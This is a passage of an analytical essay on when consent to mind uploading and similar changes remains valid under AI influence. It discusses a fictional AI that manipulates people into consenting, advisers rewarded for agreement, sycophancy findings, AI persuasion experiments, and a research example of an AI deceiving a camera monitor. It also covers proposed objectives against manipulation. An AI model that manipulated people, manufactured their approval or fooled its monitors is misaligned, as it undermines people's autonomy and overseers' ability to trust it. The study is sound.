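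Whoever presses the button chooses for everybody, but Ana, like the person who decided to cross the bridge, would be choosing for herself. An AI could therefore forbid the button and still let Ana upload, provided that she could back out until the last moment and knew that she couldn't afterward. The AI would then be treating her decision to give up control as self-direction, which a stricter reading of Ammann's account would not allow.

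### A checklist

An AI assessing someone's agreement to a major change could start with these conditions:

| Condition | How far people agree on it |
|---|---|
| She can communicate a choice | Little dispute |
| She has heard the important facts, including what nobody knows | Widely accepted, though people disagree about which facts are important |
| She understands those facts | Disputed; some think a fair chance to understand is enough |
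| She believes that the facts apply to her | Widely accepted |
| She can imagine what life after the change would be like | Disputed, because most people do this badly |
| She can reason from her own values to a decision | Widely accepted, without an agreed standard of reasoning |
| Nobody obtained her agreement by threats | Widely accepted; whether a lack of decent alternatives also matters is disputed |
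| Her desire did not come from manipulation | Disputed; Frankfurt thought a desire's origin irrelevant to responsibility |
| She can slow, stop or redirect the change | Disputed for changes that are dangerous to interrupt |
| She is not submitting to somebody else's control | Strongly disputed |

Consent must meet these conditions, but a refusal needs much less to count. A patient might refuse a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple fact, and there may be no time to correct him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent notes that current medical practice still forbids doctors to strap him down and operate. Similarly, if Ana refuses to upload because she wrongly believes that the firm sells its customers' memories, the AI may tell her the truth but must not upload her against her will.

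## Can a choice count if an AI helped to shape it?

A consent rule would stop Bruno's adviser, the AI that is rewarded for every client who agrees, from uploading him by force. The adviser could still try to influence his answer, and the rule could give it a reason to do so.

### Agreement as a target

Suppose several AIs run uploading clinics under the same consent rule. An AI that gains nothing either way has no reason to steer its clients. An AI trained to get people uploaded has a strong reason to steer them toward agreeing, because their consent is all it still needs. An AI trained to keep people biological has a similar reason to steer them toward refusing, and its job is easier because a refusal counts even when it is based on a mistake.

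Suppose an AI values each upload at V, and one more attempt at persuasion uses resources it values at c and succeeds with probability p. Another attempt is worth making whenever pV > c. If, for illustration, V is 100 and c is 0.01, the AI has an incentive to keep trying until its chance of success falls below 1 in 10,000. A human salesperson would give up much sooner, because time spent on Bruno takes time away from other clients.

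If the rule is to act on Bruno's first yes, refusals barely slow such an AI down. If he says no on Monday, it can ask again on Tuesday, but once he says yes and the technicians slice his brain, he can't withdraw his consent.

Agreement is weaker evidence of what a person wants when someone is trying to produce it. People usually sign a consent form for an operation because they want the operation, so their signature is good evidence that they do. But an AI that chooses its words by whether they lead to signatures will find some that get signatures from people who don't want the operation.

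### An AI that always asks first

*Friendship is Optimal*, a 2012 fan fiction story by Iceman, follows an AI in this position. The story's page on TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, describes the plot. The AI, Celest-A.I., runs an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Its designer gave it one drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies. It invents a form of uploading that destroys the body and moves people permanently into the game, where it can satisfy them more completely. It may not coerce anyone and must get people's consent before uploading them.

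Celest-A.I. obeys the wording of these restrictions but ignores their purpose. TV Tropes explains that the consent doesn't have to be informed, and that saying the right words is enough even if the speaker is in no state to decide. Lars, who has grown rich from the game, gets drunk on a single virtual beer, and the story hints that the AI put far more alcohol into his blood than one beer contains to make him easier to persuade. David is lonely, so the AI talks to him about his failures with women.

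The AI also needs consent to change an uploaded person's mind. After a miserable first month as a pony, Lars learns that the AI could have altered him to enjoy his new life. He complains that it should have steered him into wanting the alteration, and it stares at him until he realises that it has done so.

If saying the right words makes a choice free, the recursive rule counts Lars as a survivor, along with nearly everybody else on Earth. The consent requirement still protects the last man alive, whom Celest-A.I. never persuades. It starts to turn the planet into computing material only after he dies.

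A reader, steven bukal, took from the story that people who talk with a superintelligent AI, even casually, will probably leave in the state of mind it wants. To make this clearer, bukal suggested having Celest-A.I. tell different people contradictory things, depending on what would persuade each of them.

*Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the fan-fiction site FIMFiction, objects that real AI has turned out differently from the AI in *Friendship is Optimal*. The story draws on ideas associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in which an AI has a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and acts to get the highest score. According to the post, neither the Go-playing program AlphaGo nor the language model GPT has such a utility function, and no existing system is an agent in MIRI's sense.

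The remark about agents is out of date, since developers now offer systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The remark about utility functions has held up better, because developers don't write a goal like Celest-A.I.'s into a language model as a formula. But even without such a formula, if developers reward Bruno's adviser whenever a client agrees, training will tend to strengthen whatever ways of talking lead clients to agree. This can happen even if nothing inside the adviser represents agreement as a goal.

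### Two hundred ways to ask Bruno

Suppose the adviser has 200 ways to present uploading to Bruno. It can describe uploading as a career move, as an end to his back pain, or as something his late father would have admired. Each framing has a 2% chance of persuading him. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%.

| Framings tried | Chance that at least one succeeds |
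|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

This assumes that the failure of one framing doesn't change the next one's chance of success. Real refusals are probably connected. Suppose that nine out of ten people in Bruno's position could never be talked into uploading, and that the tenth has a 20% chance of agreeing with each framing. A single framing would still persuade 2% of people on average, but all 200 together would persuade only about 10%. Bruno might also get annoyed and stop listening.

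The adviser could also do better than the table suggests. Each refusal may show the adviser what worries Bruno most, which would improve its next attempt. With a good enough model of Bruno, it could try all 200 framings on the model and use only the best one on him. Anyone who checked the record afterwards would find only a single calm conversation in which Bruno agreed.

The 98% figure is most worrying if Bruno's answer depends on how he is asked. If he has a settled objection to uploading, repeated attempts will achieve much less.

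### Distorted judgement in ordinary conversations

Some evidence comes from people who use AI for everyday advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

Language models screened the conversations and rated the relevant ones for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, hand moral judgements over to Claude, or hand over personal decisions, such as what to say to a partner. Severe risks were rare. The models found the most common one, false beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. A conversation about uploading would probably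 be closer to the first group.

These figures describe what might happen. To estimate how often it did, Sharma and colleagues looked for users who had acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude's advice. They found distorted beliefs in about 5 of every 10,000 conversations (0.048%) and distorted actions in about 2 (0.018%). Some users had sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own.

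The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. This is weak reassurance because their method relied on users recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had shifted might have no regrets to report. If the adviser changed what Bruno cares about, he would look like a satisfied client in such data.

Satisfaction was a poor guide in another dataset, which contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users' actions or value judgements showed signs of distortion, but this was to be expected because regret was often one of those signs.

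Much of the distortion began with the users. Claude enthusiastically agreed with what they already believed, and they returned for more agreement. It seldom invented falsehoods. An AI that agrees this readily might be more dangerous to Ana than to Bruno, because she already leans towards uploading and it could remove her last doubts without trying to persuade her.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program developers use to train assistants by predicting which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing answers by the preference model's scores barely changed how often the assistant did this, so training on predicted approval neither clearly encouraged the behaviour nor removed it.

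All these rates are approximate. The rating model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Nobody had told Claude to persuade the people in those conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI systems that were instructed to persuade. The preprint reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

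In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation lasting a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. Some discussed the policy with an AI and others with a human, without being told which, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive AI moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did.

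| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had researched the issues and could win cash bonuses. Some returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they didn't improve by a statistically clear amount. In the first two experiments, 48% of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

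The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. When the researchers limited it to messages about as short and slow as the debaters', it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

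In the fourth experiment, participants received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants again for their views on the policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

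### From a policy opinion to a brain scan

These participants faced much smaller decisions than whether to let somebody slice their brain. A person may move 13 points on a policy because they had barely thought about it, and give away 21 pence because it is so little money. Most people would probably be harder to persuade on a question about their own survival, and they would have time to ask their families. The participants were also paid volunteers in online studies, who may be more willing than others to listen to a stranger.

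Other differences make Bruno's position worse. He could talk to his adviser every day for years, whereas the experiments measured the effects of short conversations and don't show whether those effects would add up over repeated ones. The adviser would also know him well and might be far more capable than the models of 2025 and 2026. Even with those models, Sharma and colleagues found users who had ended relationships or moved away because of false beliefs that Claude had endorsed.

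The fading is reassuring when only opinions are at stake, since people can change their minds back. It helps much less with destructive uploading, because the adviser's influence has to last only until the procedure starts. If Bruno's enthusiasm disappeared five months later, he could not reverse his choice, because the procedure would have destroyed his brain.

### If any AI influence spoils consent

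The strictest response is to disregard any agreement that an AI helped to produce. Bruno's yes would then be void even if his adviser had been perfectly honest. The argument for this rule is that nobody would have to work out whether Bruno's reasons were really his own. Neither he nor an official reading the transcript could do that if people can't tell when an AI is misleading them and a superintelligent AI can produce any state of mind in them.

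Hardly anyone could meet this standard. By the time a firm can upload Ana, an AI will probably have written some of what she reads about it, and her brother may have got his best arguments from one. If the standard also voids refusals that an AI helped to shape, a man who refuses because of an AI's warning has no valid answer left to give. If it voids only agreements, it becomes a ban on uploading for nearly everyone.

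A commenter on Ammann's work pointed out that powerful people have also often changed others' values for their own ends, as leaders do when they stir up nationalism. Ammann agreed that there are many such examples and replied that nobody can escape their local ideological context. Supporters of the strict view therefore have to explain why AI is different. Their best answer is that one AI could talk to everybody on Earth and push them all in the same direction, while a dishonest salesman might spoil a few hundred decisions.

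A narrower rule would disregard only the influence of an AI that gains from a particular answer, as a judge steps aside when she owns shares in one of the companies before her. This would disqualify Bruno's adviser but not an AI that only explained the scanner to Ana. The rule is awkward for a guardian AI, because an instruction to keep humanity alive gives it a stake in what people decide.

### Where advice becomes manipulation

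On a more permissive view, an AI's influence spoils people's consent only if it is hidden or exploitative. This fits how people judge one another. Most people would not object to Bruno taking advice, though they might object to what this adviser did.

Some methods are clearly unacceptable. If the adviser told Bruno that uploads never malfunction, it lied to him. If it concealed its reward, it withheld information he needed to judge its advice. If it waited until he was lonely or drunk, as Celest-A.I. did with David and Lars, it used a weakness unrelated to the merits of uploading. Such a moment might come soon, since Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations.

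It is harder to judge an adviser that says only true things, discloses its reward and approaches Bruno when he is well. If there are 60 good points to make about uploading, 30 on each side, and it mentions only the 30 in favour, most people would call that misleading. But it might instead mention all 60, in the order that its model of Bruno predicts will lead him to say yes. Every adviser has to put the points in some order, and doctors also choose their words with the patient in mind.

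The doctor and the adviser choose their explanations differently. A good doctor looks for the explanation her patient will understand best, and if the patient understands it and refuses, the explanation has still worked. Bruno's adviser looks for the explanation most likely to produce agreement, so it would drop one that helped him to understand and refuse. This difference may not appear in the conversation, since both could say the same sentences. To find it, someone would have to examine how the developers trained the adviser, or compare what it tells many clients.

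The persuasion experiments make the line harder to draw. The AI won largely by supplying more information, and informed consent requires information. An adviser that made 37 claims about uploading in 15 minutes might impress an official checking whether it had told Bruno enough. But Bruno probably wouldn't notice if some of the claims were false, and even if they were all true, he might not have time to think of objections.

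Openness isn't always enough either. Some users in the Claude study addressed it as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, so the relationship wasn't hidden from them. Sharma and colleagues ask whether such deference leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's own values. They don't treat it as harmful in itself, because adults sometimes choose to accept another's authority. Suppose one of these users agreed to upload because Claude recommended it. Someone who objects only to hidden influence would have to accept that agreement, while someone who also objects to exploitation could reject it but would have to explain when trust in an adviser becomes a weakness.

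### What people lose without AI advice

If AI were kept out of such decisions, people would have to make them with worse information. Without an AI, Bruno would learn about uploading from the firm's sales staff, his workmates and half-remembered films. An AI that had read every trial report could tell him, for example, that the procedure fails more often in people who, like him, have had a stroke. If it kept quiet to avoid influencing him, its silence would shape his choice as much as a warning would.

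The value of the advice depends on its accuracy. In the persuasion experiments, some AI models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI persuasion should be compared with what people would otherwise have heard, which is often selective or misleading too.

Ammann considers it harmful for an AI to block legitimate value change, partly because doing so limits people's freedom. She argues that a society that arbitrarily kept people from pursuits that might change their values would take away some of their power to shape their own lives. An AI could have this effect without forbidding anything. She imagines a man called George who asks his AI assistant to suggest a new hobby or community. If it considers only the values he already has, George may never discover something he would have come to love.

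She also draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of how people replace rich values with simple measures. Students who aim for high grades, for instance, may stop noticing the kinds of curiosity and wisdom that grades leave out, which makes it hard for them to correct the measure. An AI that pursued a fixed description of someone's values very efficiently could make this worse.

Bruno could lose out in the same way. If developers had built his adviser to respect his existing views at all costs, it would never have mentioned uploading, because he started with no interest in it. Twenty years later, he might still have no interest. Nobody would have manipulated him, but an AI would have determined what he considered.

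Even so, Ammann thinks AI exploiting people's changeable values is the more pressing danger at present. Her argument gives Bruno a reason to want to hear about uploading from an AI, but it doesn't make his consent valid if the AI would have kept reframing the question until he said yes.

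## How could an AI apply the test without steering the answers?

Bruno's adviser is a salesman on commission, so it has an obvious reason to influence him. A guardian AI's influence is less obvious. Its job is to find out whether people accept what is happening to them, but nearly everything it does will also affect what they accept.

### Approval the AI can manufacture

Suppose developers tell the guardian to bring about whichever changes people will endorse afterwards. For each possible action, the guardian predicts how people will judge the result. Those people will have lived through the action, so it will have shaped their judgement. The guardian can therefore raise the predicted approval by improving the result or by changing the people who judge it, and it will change the people whenever that raises approval more.

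In a hypothetical town, an AI has two plans. Under the first, it spends ten years making uploading safer, and 80% of the townspeople later approve. Under the second, it uploads everyone with today's procedure and edits the uploads to be easily pleased, so 99% later approve, and sincerely. An AI that scores plans by later approval would pick the second.

Asking people beforehand avoids this trick, though an AI can also influence people before they answer. They may also know too little to give a useful answer. A woman in 2026 can hardly say whether some form of merger in 2226 would be good, because the answer might depend on ideas nobody has had yet. The people of 2226 would understand the merger much better, but by then the AI will have had two centuries to influence what they think.

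### A chain of deferral

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, suggest getting from the first group to the second in small steps. Most of their report is about another problem, which they present as unsolved. An AI guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show, and it might find a plan that leaves a fake diamond, or a doctored picture, in front of the camera. To predict the picture correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the trick, and they want to train it to reveal it when asked. In an appendix, they ask what people could do with an AI that answered plain factual questions honestly.

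People could not simply ask it whether the distant future will be good, since that isn't a plain factual question. They could ask about tomorrow. Applied to Ana, the procedure is:

1. Ana considers possible versions of herself 24 hours from now. In one, the AI locked the door overnight and she is fine. In another, she missed a meal. She can ask the AI what happened to each of them.
2. She picks the version whose judgement she trusts most. She may pick somebody else instead, for instance if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely.
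3. The chosen delegate picks the next one in the same way, and so on for a very long time.
4. The AI chooses today's action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it.

All of this happens in the AI's predictions, because it can't consult people who don't exist yet. Christiano and colleagues don't expect the AI to predict distant opinions in any detail. It would mostly keep people safe and acquire resources and influence, which people could use once they had worked out what they wanted. Christiano and colleagues assume that an AI can do this while keeping people reasonably happy, and that people are content for it to wait.

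The same chain works with longer steps. The people of 2026 judge whether the people of 2027 are fit to judge those of 2028, and so on until somebody in 2226 judges the merger. This way, nobody has to assess a society two centuries away from their own.

Christiano and colleagues break the circle by separating the person who evaluates a future from the people living in it. In the town's case, a delegate from before the editing would ask what had happened to the uploads and learn that the AI had made them easy to please. The delegate would then decline to trust them, so their 99% approval would not count in the AI's favor.

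The protection weakens if the next step is too strange to judge. Faced with new technologies and unfamiliar ideologies, the people of one year might stop trying to judge whether the next year had gone well and just ask the AI whether everybody in it was happy. Manufactured approval could then count again. Short steps help because people usually understand next week better than next century.

The chain passes on the authority to judge, whereas the recursive rule passes on standing as a survivor. Gandhi after his sixth pill still counts as a person to protect, but the original Gandhi could refuse to make him a delegate. Drift is still possible, because each Gandhi might trust a successor slightly less pacifist than himself.

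### Fifty links

Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that something corrupts the next delegate without anybody noticing. After 50 steps, the chance that the chain is still sound is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

| Risk at each step | Sound after 10 steps | Sound after 50 steps | Sound after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |

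Shorter steps are easier to judge, but there are many more of them. Fifty years contain about 18,000 daily steps, so the daily risk would have to be about 1 in 36,000 to give the same 61% chance.

The table's figures apply only if corruption is permanent. If each step has a 1% chance of corrupting a sound delegate and a 10% chance of restoring a corrupted one, the chance of ending with a sound delegate after 50 steps rises to about 91%. Recovery might happen often after an honest mistake, because later people can discover the error. It's less likely after deliberate corruption, since a corrupted delegate may prefer successors who share the fault.

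Christiano and colleagues compare this risk to a bucket brigade and regard it as more or less inevitable. People already make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of ending up with good views depends on a long series of such choices. The AI would only be acting on judgements that people already have to make. This is a fair answer about ordinary error, but people don't usually face an opponent who can search for the weakest choice in the series, and the factual questions in step 1 might not reveal such an opponent. Ana can find out whether her future self has eaten or been shot, but she may not be able to find out that a clever conversation has distorted her values in a way that will only matter years later.

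### The other 999 viewers

In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advertisement to show someone. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her life to making them. She can review her reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. If the AI asks only her, it will conclude that the paperclip future is a great success.

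Christiano and colleagues suggest consulting all the people she could have become. Suppose the marketer had 1,000 advertisements to choose from, and only one would have made her favor the paperclip future. (They give no number, and write only that almost all the possible viewers would disagree with her.) Before seeing any advertisement, she would have trusted her 1,000 possible future selves equally. Of these, 999 think the paperclip future is terrible. An AI that averages their verdicts finds 0.1% support for it, and doesn't need to know how the advertisement worked or even that anyone was manipulating her.

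The method relies on effective manipulation being rare unless somebody searches for it. A random choice would have produced the paperclip enthusiast only one time in 1,000, but the marketer's search was certain to produce her. Bruno's adviser searched in a similar way when it tried 200 ways of presenting uploading, each with a 2% chance of persuading him. If 200 possible Brunos each heard a different presentation, about 196 would refuse.

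This can go wrong in several ways. The AI has to say what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently, which is harder than predicting what will happen, and Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could train it to do so reliably. It also needs to predict the effects of advertisements about as well as the marketer can. And if two companies are both promoting paperclips, replacing one company's advertisement may make no difference because the other's will convert her anyway, so the AI would have to vary both choices at once.

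The conditions that keep people healthy are sometimes rare. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, while the ordinary mixture keeps them sane. An average over all the mixtures would make madness look like the normal result of careful thought. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a presumption in favour of the conditions people are adapted to. This is sensible for Ana before she uploads, but it gives much less guidance afterwards, since nobody is adapted to running on a computer.

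### Filters and moral progress

A good argument can also be rare. Perhaps only one in 1,000 of the conversations a slave owner could have had in 1780 would have turned him against slavery. An AI that averaged over the 1,000 men he might have become would discount the one who changed his mind, for the same reason it discounted the paperclip enthusiast.

A defender can reply that people may choose some influences in advance. If the slave owner wants to hear his Quaker neighbour's arguments, the AI can compare only futures in which he hears them. But he then has to decide whom to listen to, and he can't use the method to find out whether the neighbour is helping or manipulating him.

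The same difficulty affects any AI that screens what people read. An ideologue might tell his AI to chat with Ana in his name, for years if necessary, until she adopts his creed and spreads it to her friends. Every message would look like normal conversation about ethics. To catch this, her own AI might model what each of her friends would naturally say and flag anything that doesn't fit as possible evidence that an attacker has manipulated that friend.

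Suppose Ana's brother thinks hard about uploading for a year and honestly reaches a conclusion nobody expected. His own assistant warns him that if he tells her, her filter will treat the message as suspicious and may block him in future, so he decides not to send it. If everybody has such a filter, new moral ideas will spread only when the filters' models predict them, and moral progress will depend more on those models than on anyone's thinking. It may also be impossible to correct a bad model, because anyone who proposes a correction looks just like an attacker trying to weaken the defence.

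The best reply is that a filter should examine what a message would do to the reader, rather than guess whether an attacker has compromised the sender. If an ideologue's AI drafts 100 messages to Ana and sends the one that will influence her most, an equally capable AI working for her can foresee the same effect. It could point out a false claim, or help her keep to any policy she has adopted on threats. After a few messages, it would also notice that their errors all push her in the same direction. It would still let through a surprising but honest letter from her brother.

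This works well for claims that somebody can check, but badly for philosophy, where Ana and her AI may both be unable to find the error. Her AI can tell that a message will change her mind about the moral status of uploads, but it never sees the 99 drafts the attacker discarded. So it can't tell whether the message is persuasive because the argument is good or because the attacker selected it.

People could also put off the hardest moral questions until the dangerous period is over, or discuss them only with people they trust. That might be wise for a society deciding what to do with the next million years, but Ana is deciding whether to upload and may not have the time.

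### Eight ways to score a changeable person

The circle doesn't depend on an AI being hostile. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a mathematical model of an AI whose actions can change what its user wants. In standard models of this type, a single fixed reward function scores each action. This one has a different reward function R_θ for each possible state of mind θ of the user, and the AI's actions affect which θ comes next. One action can therefore have two conflicting scores, and somebody has to decide which to use.

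Their main example is a man called Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100, but once he believes them, he rates it at +100. If the AI scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, converting him scores −100 at the first step and +100 at every later step. By the third step the total is +100, so the AI does best by converting him.

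Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases in which a person can change once and not change back. If the changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. Say Ana rates an ordinary day at 6 out of 10, and an edited, more cheerful Ana would rate it at 7. Even if the edit itself subtracts 100 points, the extra point per day makes up the loss in 100 days, and a guardian planning for two centuries is counting about 73,000 days.

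They compare eight objectives, all of which fail in some situation:

| Whose preferences score the AI's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI converts Bob, because he will enjoy the results |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the AI converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| The person's at the start | The AI holds people to views they would have outgrown |
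| Those the person would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help people to improve on that path, and may still push them off it |
| The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave their development unchanged | Often the AI may do nothing at all |
| The person's right now, with no planning ahead | The AI offers clickbait, which pleases at once and disappoints later |
| One set that somebody has picked out as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
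| All those the person could come to have, which must each rate the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

An AI that scores outcomes by the person's initial preferences can still change what the person wants, and it will then ignore the change. This scoring looks safest because there seems to be no point in changing someone whose new opinions won't count, but Carroll and colleagues give a counterexample adapted from Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he succeeds, and he then finds that he hates being a poet. The AI keeps him at it anyway, because only the original Derek's wishes count.

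Scoring by preferences at the end resembles a common way of training chatbots, in which human raters compare finished answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can reward a chatbot for flattering raters or hiding information from them, if doing so wins them over. The row about a correct set of preferences covers proposals to serve what an idealised version of the person would want.

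The rule in the last row comes closest to requiring consent from everyone involved. To help Ana upload, the AI would need the agreement of every Ana who could result from any of its possible actions. If one possible Ana had joined a church that condemns uploading, her disagreement alone might block the upload. Carroll and colleagues, who proposed this rule, admit that it is very cautious.

Another problem remains whichever option we choose from the table. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a man who dislikes jazz, hears a lot of it and comes to love it. Most people would object to Bob's change and welcome this one, although the mathematics is identical. A formula that uses only the scores therefore can't always distinguish legitimate value change from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues use deliberately tiny examples and assume that the AI already knows how its actions will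 affect people. If anything, that assumption strengthens their conclusion, since real systems would have to learn those effects. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

### Taking away the reward for changing minds

An AI might be safer if it gained nothing by changing people's minds, even if it sometimes changed them by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe a way to train such an AI in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it. Political opinions are one of their examples.

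They illustrate the method with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The new method treats the person's position as delicate, so training scores every plan as though the person had stayed put. The short path then counts as blocked whether or not the robot pushes, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the robot will use the short path, because it isn't trying to keep the path blocked either.

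To train Bruno's adviser like this, developers would first estimate what he would decide after reading, say, a standard leaflet. They would then reward the adviser as though he had made that decision, whatever he actually said. If they estimated that he would refuse, the adviser would get no reward for talking him into uploading. It would also get no reward for changing his mind with a good explanation, so the developers would have to reward accuracy separately.

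Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on simulated readers of recommended articles, whose tastes shifted towards whatever they were shown. Three versions of the method slowed this drift compared with ordinary training, without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations changed the readers' tastes somewhat. The method removes an incentive to influence people, but an AI trained with it can still influence them by accident, so the method is safe only if accidental influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political opinions might be robust enough because those opinions already face pressure from many sides, but someone who talks to a single AI every day for thirty years has much less of that protection.

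The reward is also hard to calculate. No experiment can show both what Bruno did after talking to the adviser and what he would have done after reading the leaflet. Beyond a single step, developers need a simulation or extra assumptions about cause and effect. A poor estimate of how Bruno would have responded to the leaflet would give the adviser the wrong incentives.

Carroll and colleagues place this approach in the fourth row of their table, with objectives based on how people would have developed without the AI. Derek's case shows why the lack of a motive may not be enough. An AI could push him into poetry only to fulfil his ambition and gain nothing from the change in his preferences, and he would still end up hating his life.

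### An allowance for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the position that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and ask how to limit it. They criticise the last rule in the table because it would so often recommend doing nothing. In its place they let the AI pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it must not set people's immediate wants too far against their goals, identity and deeper values.
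- **Reflective endorsement:** people should not end up rejecting what happened when they look back.
- **Bounded influence:** it may move their preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have been.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it must not increase the factual errors on which their preferences rest.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

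Reflective endorsement alone would restore the original problem, because the AI has influenced the people who are looking back. The limit on influence is meant to prevent the AI from producing their approval. It caps the gap between a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and those under some baseline, both at any one time and in total over the whole period.

If an AI shifts Ana's preferences by a lasting 0.5, a budget of 10 runs out after 20 periods, even if she never changes again, because the shift counts against the budget in every period. Over a long enough life, a fixed budget would forbid every lasting change, including ones she was glad of. Developers could avoid this with a larger budget or a different baseline. For example, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI teacher with a human tutor, because a teacher who changed nothing would be useless. They also concede that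 a baseline of no intervention does not suit someone whose existing preferences come from addiction.

The constraint on factual errors would stop Bruno's adviser from claiming that uploads never malfunction, but the adviser could still tell him 30 true things in favour of uploading, provided his beliefs became no less accurate. The last constraint is closest to self-direction, because it protects Bruno's ability to change course while his wishes are unclear. Destructive uploading closes off more options than almost anything else he could do.

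Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the baseline and the method of measuring preferences to others, though these choices would decide most real cases. They also don't report any tests. A developer who picked a generous budget and one who picked a tiny budget could both claim to have followed the framework, but their AIs would treat Bruno very differently.

### What one developer promises

Companies already publish some rules on how AI may influence people. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* commits the company not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. It also says that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped.

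For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also says that people should be able to see the important rules and reasons behind a model's behaviour. ChatGPT would seem to violate this if it advised clients about uploading and concealed a reward for getting them to do it. If a clinic built the adviser on an OpenAI model, the ban on manipulation could still apply, but this promise of openness would not.

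A guardian AI with its own standing goal would also fit poorly with OpenAI's general approach. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and it gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons.

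A model that only follows instructions has less reason to push people towards a future it has judged best for them. But a persuasive model can influence what people tell it to do. If Bruno's adviser spent a year making him keen to upload, it would still be following his instructions when he told it to book the scanner.

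## What if refusing to change costs too much?

Unlike Bruno, Chen has no adviser trying to influence him. Nobody has deceived or threatened him. He agrees to upload only because employers in his trade no longer hire anyone who hasn't.

### Unfree, or only unlucky?

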